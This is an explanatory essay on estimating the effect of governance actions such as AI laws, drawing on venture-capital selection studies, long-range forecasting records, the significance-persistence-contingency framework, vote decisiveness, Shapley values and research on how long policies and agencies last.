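Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, and the money they later make or lose helps show how well they chose. Their returns are very unequal, like the effects of public programmes. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at American start-ups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total returns.

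One large and successful firm gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in score account for about 1% of the variation in returns. The companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. In a separate sample of angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups, the correlation was below 0.1.

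These data include only the companies that the investors chose to fund. If the investors had already rejected the weak proposals, the rest might all have looked promising, and small differences in their scores would mean little. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, point out that such a sample can't show how well investors tell good proposals from bad ones overall. Measuring that requires data on the proposals they turned down.

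Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, got those data from a small Chicago fund. The fund considered 8,815 companies between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 of them after close analysis, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then checked how much venture money each company had raised by March 2024. The results below are for companies in the American Midwest, where the fund wanted to invest.

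| Later venture funding | Fund invested | Scored but turned down | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 million | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| At least $25 million | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| At least $50 million | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but those in the last row are not. The fund's help could explain some of its companies' success. Jang and Kaplan think selection explains more, because the fund gave little advice on running a business and most of the companies it turned down after scoring found other investors. The gap between the two groups it didn't fund is cleaner evidence, since neither received its money.

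How much a company raises also depends on the judgement of other investors, who may share the fund's tastes. But the amount raised does track returns. Of the fund's 26 investments that had raised at least $10 million, half were worth more than three times what the fund had paid, compared with 6 of the 63 that had raised less.

The fund's recall was low. The percentages imply that about 430 of some 5,400 Midwestern companies raised $10 million or more, and that the fund had invested in about 36 of them, or 9%. Even if all 114 of its investments had been in such companies, it would have covered only 27% of them. Investors seldom look at the successful companies they missed. Bessemer Ventures is an exception. It turned down Google, and it jokes on its website about the winners it passed on.

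| Who chose | Later test | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings (Risi and colleagues) | Historians selected the cable | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Trained model (Risi and colleagues) | Historians selected the cable | 0.05% | 13.5% | 16% |
| Journalists reviewing sessions of Congress | Specialists called the law a landmark | 1.2% | about 70% | about 70% |
| Venture fund (Jang and Kaplan) | Company raised at least $10 million | 8% | 32% | about 9% |

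The choices in every row beat chance, by a factor of between 4 and 260. The factors aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible factor depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 8%, even a perfect investor could beat chance only by a factor of about 13.

The fund scored each company on its team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round. The team score predicted whether a company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or more. The product score did predict the larger amounts, and companies with high scores on both product and market were 28 percentage points more likely to reach $10 million. Yet the team score differed most between the companies the fund chose and those it turned down. With laws, too, skilful sponsors may help predict whether a bill will pass but be a poor guide to how much it will change.

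Scott and colleagues found that foresight also depends on the field. They studied 652 business ideas that people connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought to a free mentoring service between 2005 and 2012. Experienced entrepreneurs and executives read a short standard summary of each idea and said whether they wanted to work on it. The founders never learned how many had volunteered, so the number couldn't encourage or discourage them. About 22% of the ideas became businesses with regular sales. An idea that attracted one standard deviation more interest than average was 3.8 percentage points more likely to become such a business.

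The whole relationship between the mentors' judgements and later success came from fields that depend on research, such as medical devices and energy, and especially from ideas with academic work or a patent application behind them. Scott and colleagues found no evidence that the mentors could predict which consumer websites and business software would succeed. Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little experience of the industry, which suggests that the value lay in combining many different opinions. This supports asking a varied group to judge a governance action. The difference between fields also suggests that judgements deserve more confidence when an action has something concrete to examine, such as a rule that names the machines it covers, than when it is a statement of principles.

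Venture firms invest in stages because their foresight is weak, and forecasters can adjust for their own weak foresight by moving confident estimates closer to the base rate.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The effects of a pivotal action last, so judging it means looking decades ahead, and there are few records of how well anyone does this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that they were often too vague to score, and that the facts needed to check even a precise one can be hard to obtain.

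The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept usable records of expert forecasts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covered mostly forecasts of one to five years. Experts had trouble beating both well-informed people from other fields and a simple extrapolation of past frequencies for leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock did not find that experts do no better than chance, though many readers took the book to show this.

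A few of his participants also made 25-year forecasts, which could be scored by 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, participants gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to borders, including secessions. The paper uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

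| Forecasts | Average Brier score | Score for always giving the overall frequency | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

All four groups beat a forecaster who knew exactly how often such events would happen but nothing about individual countries. That is impressive, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew those frequencies. Specialists did clearly better than other participants on nuclear weapons, but not on border disputes. Participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, as Kennedy had in 1963, though specialists did so less. Errors on both subjects grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

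*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how well the forecasts ranked countries. Its score is the chance that a country where the event happened had received a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. For borders, the score was 0.86 over five years, the easiest period. The paper attributes such high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually good participants.

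The sample is small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, of whom only four counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 took part in 1997, of whom only 11 did. Within 25 years the answer was yes to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12%, but those five came from three countries: India, counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea, each counted twice because Tetlock and colleagues had asked about them in both years. The rate for the border questions was 23%. The participants also answered quickly, on a scale in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

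The results also depend on how a few historical events turned out. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if those events had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

These forecasts were also easier to make than judgments about governance actions. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and left out countries such as Iceland that were never likely to want a bomb. Someone judging new AI laws starts with a longer list and a lower base rate, and also has to forecast how much difference each law will make. A participant who gave Egypt a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear power had not said how much higher that chance would have been without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only the 10% forecast can be scored against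 events.

For AI, people disagree even about forecasts of events. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, about short-run and long-run threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two groups then exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither materially changed the other's views. Discussion alone may therefore not settle the disagreements about AI that lead people to judge the same treaty differently.

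## Splitting the effect into parts and asking what would have happened anyway

People who disagree about a treaty can find out why more easily if each of them estimates its effect in parts. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) splits an effect into the three factors in its title, which are multiplied to give the whole. One person may expect the treaty to collapse within five years, which lowers its persistence, while the other expects governments to hold back even without it, which lowers its contingency. If each estimate is off by a factor of two, the product is off by a factor of eight at most. Some actions do hundreds of times as much as others, so even rough estimates can be useful.

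### The three factors

The framework starts with a state of affairs that an action brings about or prolongs, such as "developers submit their largest models to an outside check". Let V be the total value of that state and T the time it lasts, given that somebody takes the action. ΔV and ΔT are the differences between V and T and their counterfactual values. The factors are:

- size = ΔV/ΔT, the average value of each extra unit of time;
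- duration = T;
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the time that is owed to the action.

MacAskill and colleagues call size "significance" and duration "persistence". When we multiply significance, persistence and contingency, ΔT and T cancel and leave ΔV. A contingency of 1 means the state would never have existed without the action, and 0 means it would have lasted just as long without the action.

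*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates size and duration with choices the city of Oslo might make. The city could spend the same sum on flu vaccines or snow sculptures. Both matter for one winter, but the vaccines do more good, so their effect has the greater size. Stone sculptures would be less pretty than snow ones but last longer, so their effect has the greater duration.

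MacAskill and colleagues work through a case with four periods, in which the state would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 if it were present. Without the action, it would exist only in periods 2 and 3, and the action adds periods 1 and 4.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value while the state is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the action | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the action | yes | yes | yes | yes |

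The two extra periods are worth 1 + 8 = 9, so the size is 9/2, or 4.5. The duration is 4 and the contingency is 2/4, or 0.5. The product is 4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9, which matches the value of the extra periods. Using the average value of all four periods (3.75) as the size would give 7.5, and using the average of the two periods that would have happened anyway (3) would give 6. To estimate size, we need the average value of the extra periods, which may differ a lot from that of a typical period.

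These definitions work best when an action adds time without changing what the state is worth in the years it would have existed anyway. Suppose an amendment doubles a law's value from 5 units a year to 10, and the law would have stayed in force for the same ten years without it. The amendment adds 50 units but no time, so ΔT is zero and size is undefined. For such cases MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version, in which size is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. The amended law then has a size of 10, a duration of 10 and a contingency of 0.5, which gives 50. In the four-period case, the second version gives 3.75 × 4 × 0.6, which is again 9. Size no longer depends on the counterfactual here, but contingency is harder to estimate because it must account for everything the action changed.

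Most laws affect more than one thing. A licensing law might lead to outside checks and also delay useful medical software. The judge can estimate each effect separately and add them, counting the delay as negative. MacAskill and colleagues warn that it is often difficult to list effects that add up this way.

### Averages under uncertainty

A forecaster doesn't know V or T, only a range of possible values. She can work out ΔV in each scenario and then take its expected value, or she can use expected values from the start. In the second method, with E for "expected", size becomes ΔEV/ΔET, duration becomes ET, and contingency becomes ΔET/ET. Their product is exactly ΔEV, the change in expected value.

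It is a mistake to estimate the average size, duration and contingency separately and then multiply them. Suppose a new law is equally likely to prove popular or unpopular. If it is popular, it will last, but other politicians would soon have passed it anyway.

| | Popular | Unpopular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (value per extra year) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duration in years | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Contingency | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
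| Effect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying the separate averages gives about 30, three times the true figure. The definitions for uncertain cases avoid this error. The law adds two years in either scenario, so contingency is 2/11, and the product is 5 × 11 × 2/11 = 10.

If we swap the contingencies, so that the long-lasting law is the one nobody else would have passed, the effects become 100 and 1. The average effect is about 50, but the separate averages still multiply to 30. So multiplying the same three averages can give an estimate that is far too high or too low. The estimate is too high when whatever makes a law last also makes other people likely to pass it, which seems common in politics.

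A few unlikely scenarios can also dominate the average. Jakob worries about outcomes with a probability of perhaps 1% to 5% and an impact at least 100 times that of the most likely ones. If an action has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does 1 unit, its expected effect is about 3 units. Two thirds of that comes from the 2% scenario, about which the person judging the action has the least evidence.

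Proposals need one more factor, the probability that the state of affairs comes about. MacAskill and colleagues therefore also give a four-factor version, in which size and duration are conditional on the state coming about. If a draft treaty would be worth 4 units a year for 25 years and has a 20% chance of adoption, its expected value is 4 × 25 × 0.2, or 20 units.

In this version, contingency is the percentage change in expected value that extra effort causes. For a small effort, it is the sum of the percentage changes in size, duration and probability. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 20% to 21%, a 5% increase. Better drafting makes the treaty last 2% longer, but a concession to reluctant states makes it worth 1% less each year. Contingency is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6%, so the campaign adds about 6% of the treaty's expected value of 20 units, or 1.2 units. Listing the three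 changes separately shows whether an advocate is claiming to make a treaty better, longer-lasting or more likely.

### Who else was about to act

Estimating contingency is the hardest part. The tests for historical counterfactuals help with past cases. For a new action, someone assessing it can start by looking for other people who are ready to do the same thing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented two rescue missions, retold in Carter's *Dilemmas*, that show why this matters. In the first, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that saves them. Three are already going. You could join them or save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, but a fifth person will take your place if you leave. If you join, you may credit yourself with a share of the hundred lives, but the miners would have been saved without you,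 and the ten people die. In the second, there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the hundred lives, you will leave to save the fifty. But you should stay, because the hundred die if you leave.

In governance, the actor who would have stepped in anyway may be another ministry with a draft rule, an allied government, a court with a pending case or a company that plans to adopt the practice for commercial reasons. Evidence of their plans often appears in consultation papers, budget lines and bills in other legislatures. Anyone assessing an action should look for this evidence beforehand, because once the action is taken, the others have no reason to continue and their plans are easy to forget.

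The replacement might have been weaker. Suppose a binding law is worth 5 units a year for 30 years, and that without it a ministry would have issued voluntary guidance worth half as much over the same period. The law's effect is 75 units, not 150, so its contingency is 0.5 in the version that divides ΔV by V.

The judge should also count what others do with the time or money that an action frees up. *Shapley values* (2019), a post by Nuño Sempere about how to share out credit, gives an example from charity. The Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to mosquito nets. Otherwise, the British government's aid department would have paid $500,000 for nets, and it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's effect is therefore worth $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000, the same as $750,000 spent on nets. Similarly, if one campaign group drafts a bill that another was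 about to draft, whatever the second group does instead is part of the effect.

### How soon somebody else would have acted

If others would have acted eventually, the action's effect depends on how long they would have taken. Suppose an action now would start a state of affairs that lasts 30 years. Without the action, there is a fixed chance h at the end of each year that somebody else starts it, and it then continues until the same 30-year mark. On average, the action adds (1 − (1 − h)^30)/h years of that state of affairs.

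| Annual chance that somebody else acts | Expected years added | Contingency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 15.7 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.07 |

A judge who can't decide between 5% and 20% is therefore unsure of the effect by a factor of three, before considering anything about the law itself. Still, she can argue for or against a figure of 20% with evidence, such as how often similar governments have adopted similar rules. That is easier than arguing about whether a law "would have happened anyway".

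An action that only brings a law forward can have a much smaller effect than one that causes it. Suppose a law takes effect at the start of 2027, is worth 5 units a year and stops mattering at the end of 2056. If nobody else would ever have passed it, its contingency is 1 and its effect is 5 × 30 × 1 = 150 units. If another government would have passed it three years later, its contingency is 3/30 and its effect is 15 units. American funding for dismantling Soviet warheads may mostly have sped up dismantling that would have happened anyway.

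A low contingency doesn't always mean a small effect, though. If the law's main purpose is to get inspectors into laboratories before companies build the most dangerous systems, the first three years might be worth 40 units each and the remaining 27 years 1 unit each. The contingency is still 0.1, but the size is 40, so the earlier start accounts for 40 × 30 × 0.1 = 120 of the law's 147 units. An advocate who claims that a three-year head start is pivotal has to explain why those three years matter so much more than the later ones.

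Passing the law earlier may also not keep it in force for longer. If the law would last 30 years whenever it passed, then passing it in 2027 instead of 2030 only moves that period forward. The effect is the value of having the law in 2027–2029 minus the value of having it in 2057–2059, which could be negative. The three-factor formula fails here because ΔT is zero, but a graph can still show the effect. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of the world at each moment against time, so the effect of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. Ord separates speeding up progress, which gives people earlier access to what later years would have brought, from lasting changes such as preventing extinction.

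Jakob uses the same idea to choose between two equally valuable measures. If measure A would happen one step from now without help and measure B two steps from now, someone who can bring about only one today should choose B. He accepts the objection that if A happens today, B might happen tomorrow and leave the world just as well off, so his advice holds only if the two measures compete for the same limited time or money.

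### How close the decision was

The margin of a vote matters when judging a contribution to a law's passage, such as a grant, a campaign or one state's ratification, although it doesn't show how much difference the law makes. The expected effect of a contribution is the chance that it decides the result, multiplied by the difference the result makes.

In a committee of nine where five votes are enough, a member decides the result only if the other eight split four against four. If each of the eight has an independent 50% chance of voting yes, the probability of that split is 70/256, or about 27%. If a treaty needs ratification by all four of its states, one state's ratification is decisive only if the other three also ratify.

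| Chance that each of the others agrees | Decisive in a committee of nine | Decisive when all four states must ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 14% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 73% |

When everyone else already agrees, one more supporter matters least under majority rule and most when the decision must be unanimous. A funder helping a popular bill through a legislature may therefore be wasting money, while the same sum spent on persuading the last reluctant party to a treaty could decide whether it is adopted.

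The table assumes the others vote independently, but members of a party usually vote together, so it is often better to estimate the total directly. Suppose a legislature has 101 members and a bill needs 51 votes. A forecaster thinks the bill will get between 40 and 60 votes without a campaign, with all 21 totals equally likely. A campaign that wins over three members changes the result only if the total would have been 48, 49 or 50, so it has a 3 in 21 chance, or 14%, of deciding the result. If she had expected between 55 and 75 votes, that chance would be zero.

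The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36%, refused to ratify. The rest could not reach 55% without Russia, which had produced about 17%, so the treaty took effect only after Russia ratified it in 2004. Russia's decision was about as decisive as a ratification can be, but it had little effect on global emissions because Kyoto itself changed them little.

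Crossing other thresholds changes only when the outcome happens. If a treaty needs 20 ratifications to take effect and 30 states will probably ratify it eventually, the twentieth state's ratification makes it take effect sooner than if it had waited for the next state to ratify.

A defeated bill can also come back, and a narrow defeat may encourage its sponsors to try again. Suppose the campaign to win over three members is for the law worth 5 units a year for 30 years. If a defeat would be final, the campaign's expected effect is 14% of 150 units, or about 21. If the bill would have an even chance of passing in each later year, winning now brings the law forward by only two years on average, which is worth 10 units. The campaign's expected effect is then about 1.4 units, a fifteenth as much, even though the vote is just as close.

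### The objection that effects belong to many people

In *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Weiler (2024) doubts that we can credit an effect to one actor at all. She argues that what an action achieves depends on what other people do afterwards, that whether anyone can take it depends on what others did before, and that the person who takes it was shaped by parents, colleagues and a whole culture.

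One of her examples is the polio vaccine, which did little good until governments and private organisations distributed it and people agreed to take it. Another is the American president, who can do little about health care or technology without many other people. She suspected that if we divided the credit among everyone involved, nobody's share would be orders of magnitude larger than anyone else's. If the same were true of laws, no single law would be pivotal.

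However, a person's share of the credit is different from the difference they make. In the rescue mission without a fifth person, four people save a hundred miners, and each makes a difference of a hundred lives, because all the miners would die if any one rescuer left. The difference a person makes is reduced when somebody else would have done the same thing, not when more people contribute. How much difference the inventors of the polio vaccine made therefore depends on how soon another laboratory would have succeeded, not on how many nurses gave the injections.

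As one commenter on Weiler's essay argued, to choose between actions we need only compare the histories they lead to, regardless of who gets the credit. Another, Jeff Kaufman, asked about two people in similar jobs who donate to the same effective charities, one giving $100,000 a year and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that, other things being equal, the first has 100 times the impact. On the presidency, a commenter pointed out that Congress is about as powerful as the president but has more than 500 members who share that power. Another guessed that a president's lifetime impact was about 100 times that of an average member. These are guesses, but they concern power over decisions, which many people can share unequally.

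Two weeks after publishing the essay, Weiler partly changed her mind. She tentatively accepted that differences in impact follow a power law in some kinds of decision, and that counting the people who support an action flattens the distribution without necessarily removing the extremes. She still thinks that judging individuals separately makes it easy to overlook collective projects and the people whose work makes others' achievements possible. That point matters for forecasting, because a law needs inspectors, judges and later governments that keep paying for it. A forecaster who treats their cooperation as certain, instead of estimating its probability, will overestimate the law's effect.

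### Why the differences do not add up

The differences that individual parties make don't always add up to the value of what they achieve together. *Shapley values* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each have $1,000, and a project that costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. If they fund it together, each makes a difference of 15, since the project would fail if either withdrew, and the two differences sum to 30. The sum can also be too small. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, neither made any difference to whether the world got it, though it was worth a great deal.

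The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly among the parties. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. If Alice joins first she adds nothing, and if she joins second she adds 15, so her share is 7.5, and so is Bob's. In another example, a government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The reminders would be useless without the government's clinics, so the charity adds nothing if it joins first and 500,000 if it joins second. Its share is therefore 250,000 people, and the government's is 3.25 million.

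These shares are a poor guide to whether an action is pivotal, though they may be a fair way to divide a prize. If we count the government as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 people, but the charity still makes a difference of 500,000.

Judging one party's effect at a time can still lead a group to a worse result. Suppose Alice and Bob could instead fund two other projects, Q and R, which cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each, for a total of 20 compared with 15 for P. If each expects the other to fund P, each will compare 15 with 10 and fund P too. *Shapley values* concludes that both should maximise their Shapley shares, which are 10 for the separate projects and 7.5 for P. That works while both are still free to choose. If Bob has already paid for half of P and cannot get his money back, Alice should complete it, because doing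 so adds 15 units, while funding Q or R would add only 10.

Philosophers have found it hard to decide whether such cases need a separate principle. Parfit had argued in an earlier book that we must sometimes consider the effects of what a group does together. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim and wrote that we never need to. In practice, someone judging an action can compare the options that are open. If two funders can make an agreement, making it is one of those options, and its value is the 5 units by which Q and R together beat P.

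The same reasoning applies to rules that cover only some developers. In an example from *Shapley values*, ten people each copy a harmful language model and release it, and all the damage comes with the first release. No one person's release makes a difference, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. A rule that stops one of them, or even nine, therefore has a contingency of zero, while a rule that stops all ten prevents the whole harm. When several developers are about to do the same dangerous thing, anyone who multiplies the share of developers a rule covers by the total harm will overestimate every rule that leaves one of them out.

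## Judging how long an effect would last

Estimates of duration, the second of the three factors, vary widely. Charities that campaign for new policies have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by only about five years. Measurements of ordinary policies suggest that this is much too short, but AI could make an effect shorter or longer than usual.

An action's effects can outlast the action. The World Health Organization ended its smallpox campaign after declaring the disease eradicated in 1980, and the benefit has continued. By contrast, a requirement to submit AI models for outside checks does nothing once a legislature repeals it or inspectors stop enforcing it. Most AI rules are more like this requirement than the smallpox campaign, so a forecaster needs to know how long governments leave policies in place.

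### Narrow wins and narrow losses

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would have been misleading, because the winners were more popular from the start and might have become law anyway. His abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a dataset of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that won 50.5% of the vote probably had much the same appeal as one that won 49.5%, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. On average, narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore differ only in whether they passed, so later differences between them measure the effect of passing. Economists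 call this a regression discontinuity design.

A hundred years after close US referendums, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted in the first years or decades after their defeat, but few were adopted later. The gap was already over 40 percentage points after 20 years and stayed there. It was about the same for policies that Freitas-Groff rated as important as for minor ones. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States showed a similar pattern.

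Roughly speaking, about 40% of the losers pass fairly soon and the rest hardly ever do. This record does not fit a model in which somebody else has the same chance of acting every year. At 5% a year, for example, 79% of the losers would have passed within 30 years.

The comparison is also complicated because the losing side may try again. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) illustrates the problem with local spending referendums. If a district narrowly rejects a proposal and approves another one later, a comparison of later outcomes mixes the effects of both votes. The 40-point gap is therefore what a campaigner gains by getting an existing measure passed when its sponsors may return after a defeat. If nobody would try again, the gain is larger, and Freitas-Groff puts it at about 60 points, assuming that a win has the same later effect on the first attempt as on any other.

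The gap already accounts for what would have happened anyway, so it combines duration and contingency from the three-factor framework. Multiplying the study's extra years by contingency would therefore count contingency twice. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years on average, but a gap of 40 to 50 percentage points over a century amounts to only 40 to 50 extra years. The rest comes from extending the curve beyond the data, and only votes held before about 1923 are old enough to follow for a full century.

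Close votes may also be unusual. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs with an Application to School Expenditure Referenda* (2025) finds that house prices rose in districts where voters narrowly approved school spending, but warns that the effect could differ in size or even direction where the vote was lopsided, because those districts differ in other ways. Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55% support and found a gap about 25% smaller after 100 years, since popular policies are more likely to pass eventually. He also found that when a policy is easy to bargain over, as taxes are, a weaker version often passes after a defeat. An AI bill with a dozen negotiable duties is closer to a tax in this respect than to a yes-or-no ballot question.

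Freitas-Groff's best explanation for why policies persist is that people stop paying attention after the vote. He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy or that policies create their own support. Policies were less likely to last if they had received more news coverage before the election or directly affected more people. This suggests that the most famous AI laws will not last as long as technical clauses that few voters have heard of.

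### Repealed laws and abolished agencies

Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012. They reported in a blog post for LSE (2015) that repeals came in bursts, mostly when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, Ragusa plots the risk of repeal for landmark laws alone. It rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily. A forecaster should therefore consider when a law's opponents might next control the legislature, and treat a quiet first year or two as weak evidence that the law will last.

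The falling risk of repeal is also weaker evidence of entrenchment than it seems. Suppose half of all laws are fragile, with a 10% chance of repeal each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance. The average risk starts at 5.25% a year and falls to 1.6% after 20 years because legislators have repealed most of the fragile laws, even though no individual law has become harder to repeal. So we can't assume that a new law will grow safer with age, but we can expect a law to last longer if it has already survived hostile majorities.

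A forecast of how long an effect will last should name the provision that produces it, because a law can survive after some of its provisions are removed. For example, according to Scheffler (2024), the Affordable Care Act withstood more than 2,000 legal challenges and over 70 attempts at repeal in Congress in its first decade. But Congress removed parts of it, including the tax penalty for people without insurance and a tax on expensive health plans that had never taken effect.

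In Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa explains that repeal is hard because it often takes something away from a group that will notice, while spreading the benefits thinly over everyone else. The party that passed the law also defends it as part of its reputation. This implies that a law is vulnerable when people notice its costs more than its benefits. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which Congress passed in 1988 to protect older Americans from very large medical bills and repealed the next year. Better-off pensioners had to pay an extra premium, and many already had similar cover. An AI safety rule may be in the same position, since developers feel its cost every month and the public can't see the accidents it prevents.

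Studies of how long agencies last reach very different figures. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, which implies a loss of about 0.3% a year. David Lewis found that by 1997 the federal government had ended 62% of the agencies it had created since 1946. Kaufman started with organisations that had already survived to 1923, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation and so included those that lasted only a short time. Lewis's group is the right comparison for a new AI agency. Lewis later found that agencies with more legal protection from presidential control lasted longer.

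### A short period of choice, then rising costs

Political scientists use the idea of critical junctures to explain why some decisions last. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a period, short compared with the process it starts, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. Ordinary constraints loosen, leaders have more options, and what they choose limits what their successors can do. A juncture belongs to a particular institution, so a crisis that opens up a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged.

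Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the role of power with the rule of the road. Officials made keeping right the rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. The rule did not emerge by accident from a few drivers' early choices that others then followed.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains how such a choice can become harder to reverse. It calls a process path dependent, in a narrow sense, if each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more attractive. This happens as people learn how an arrangement works, invest in it and expect others to follow it. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this because laws bind everyone, those in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour, and it is hard to tell which policies are failing.

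He illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls could settle anywhere, and the early draws affect it most. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn already holds 50 red and 50 black balls raises the expected share only to 50.5%. So an early rule may have a much greater effect than an identical later one. But even with the extra red ball at the start, there is a 25% chance that most of the balls end up black.

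Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a score for how critical a juncture was:

(P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a year of negotiation raises the chance that an inspection system exists 20 years later from 10% to 60%. The score is 0.33 × 3.0, or about 1. An hour's meeting that raises the chance of an outcome ten hours later from 90% to 95% scores 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.1. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking and do not expect historians to calculate scores. But it does show a problem for AI rules. If legislators negotiate for three years over something that matters only three years later, the last term is ln 1 and the score is zero.

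Critics object that scholars find junctures by starting from a known change and looking backwards. Capoccia and Kelemen agree that many do, and recommend including near misses, in which large changes were possible but the old order survived, and recording the options that leaders considered and rejected. This only partly helps a forecaster. She can see that many options are open, but the definition also requires that they close afterwards, which she has to predict. She can at least write the prediction down, for example that within five years no major party will propose abolishing a new AI inspectorate.

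Pierson's evidence that organisations persist needs the same caution. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to only one sex). In the late 1990s, 26 of them were still above that mark. But Skocpol selected only associations that had already grown very large, so we can't use the figure to estimate how long a new one will last.

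Claims that effects last for centuries are even less reliable. Many economists have reported that events such as the slave trade or medieval pogroms still shape the places where they happened. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, points out that neighbouring places resemble one another, so maps of two unrelated things can match by chance. He compared pairs of random maps at 200 places. When values remained correlated over up to about a third of the map's width, nearly half of the comparisons were statistically significant by the usual test, though only about 5% should be. He then examined 27 published studies, and only about a quarter of the results held up against random patterns of this kind.

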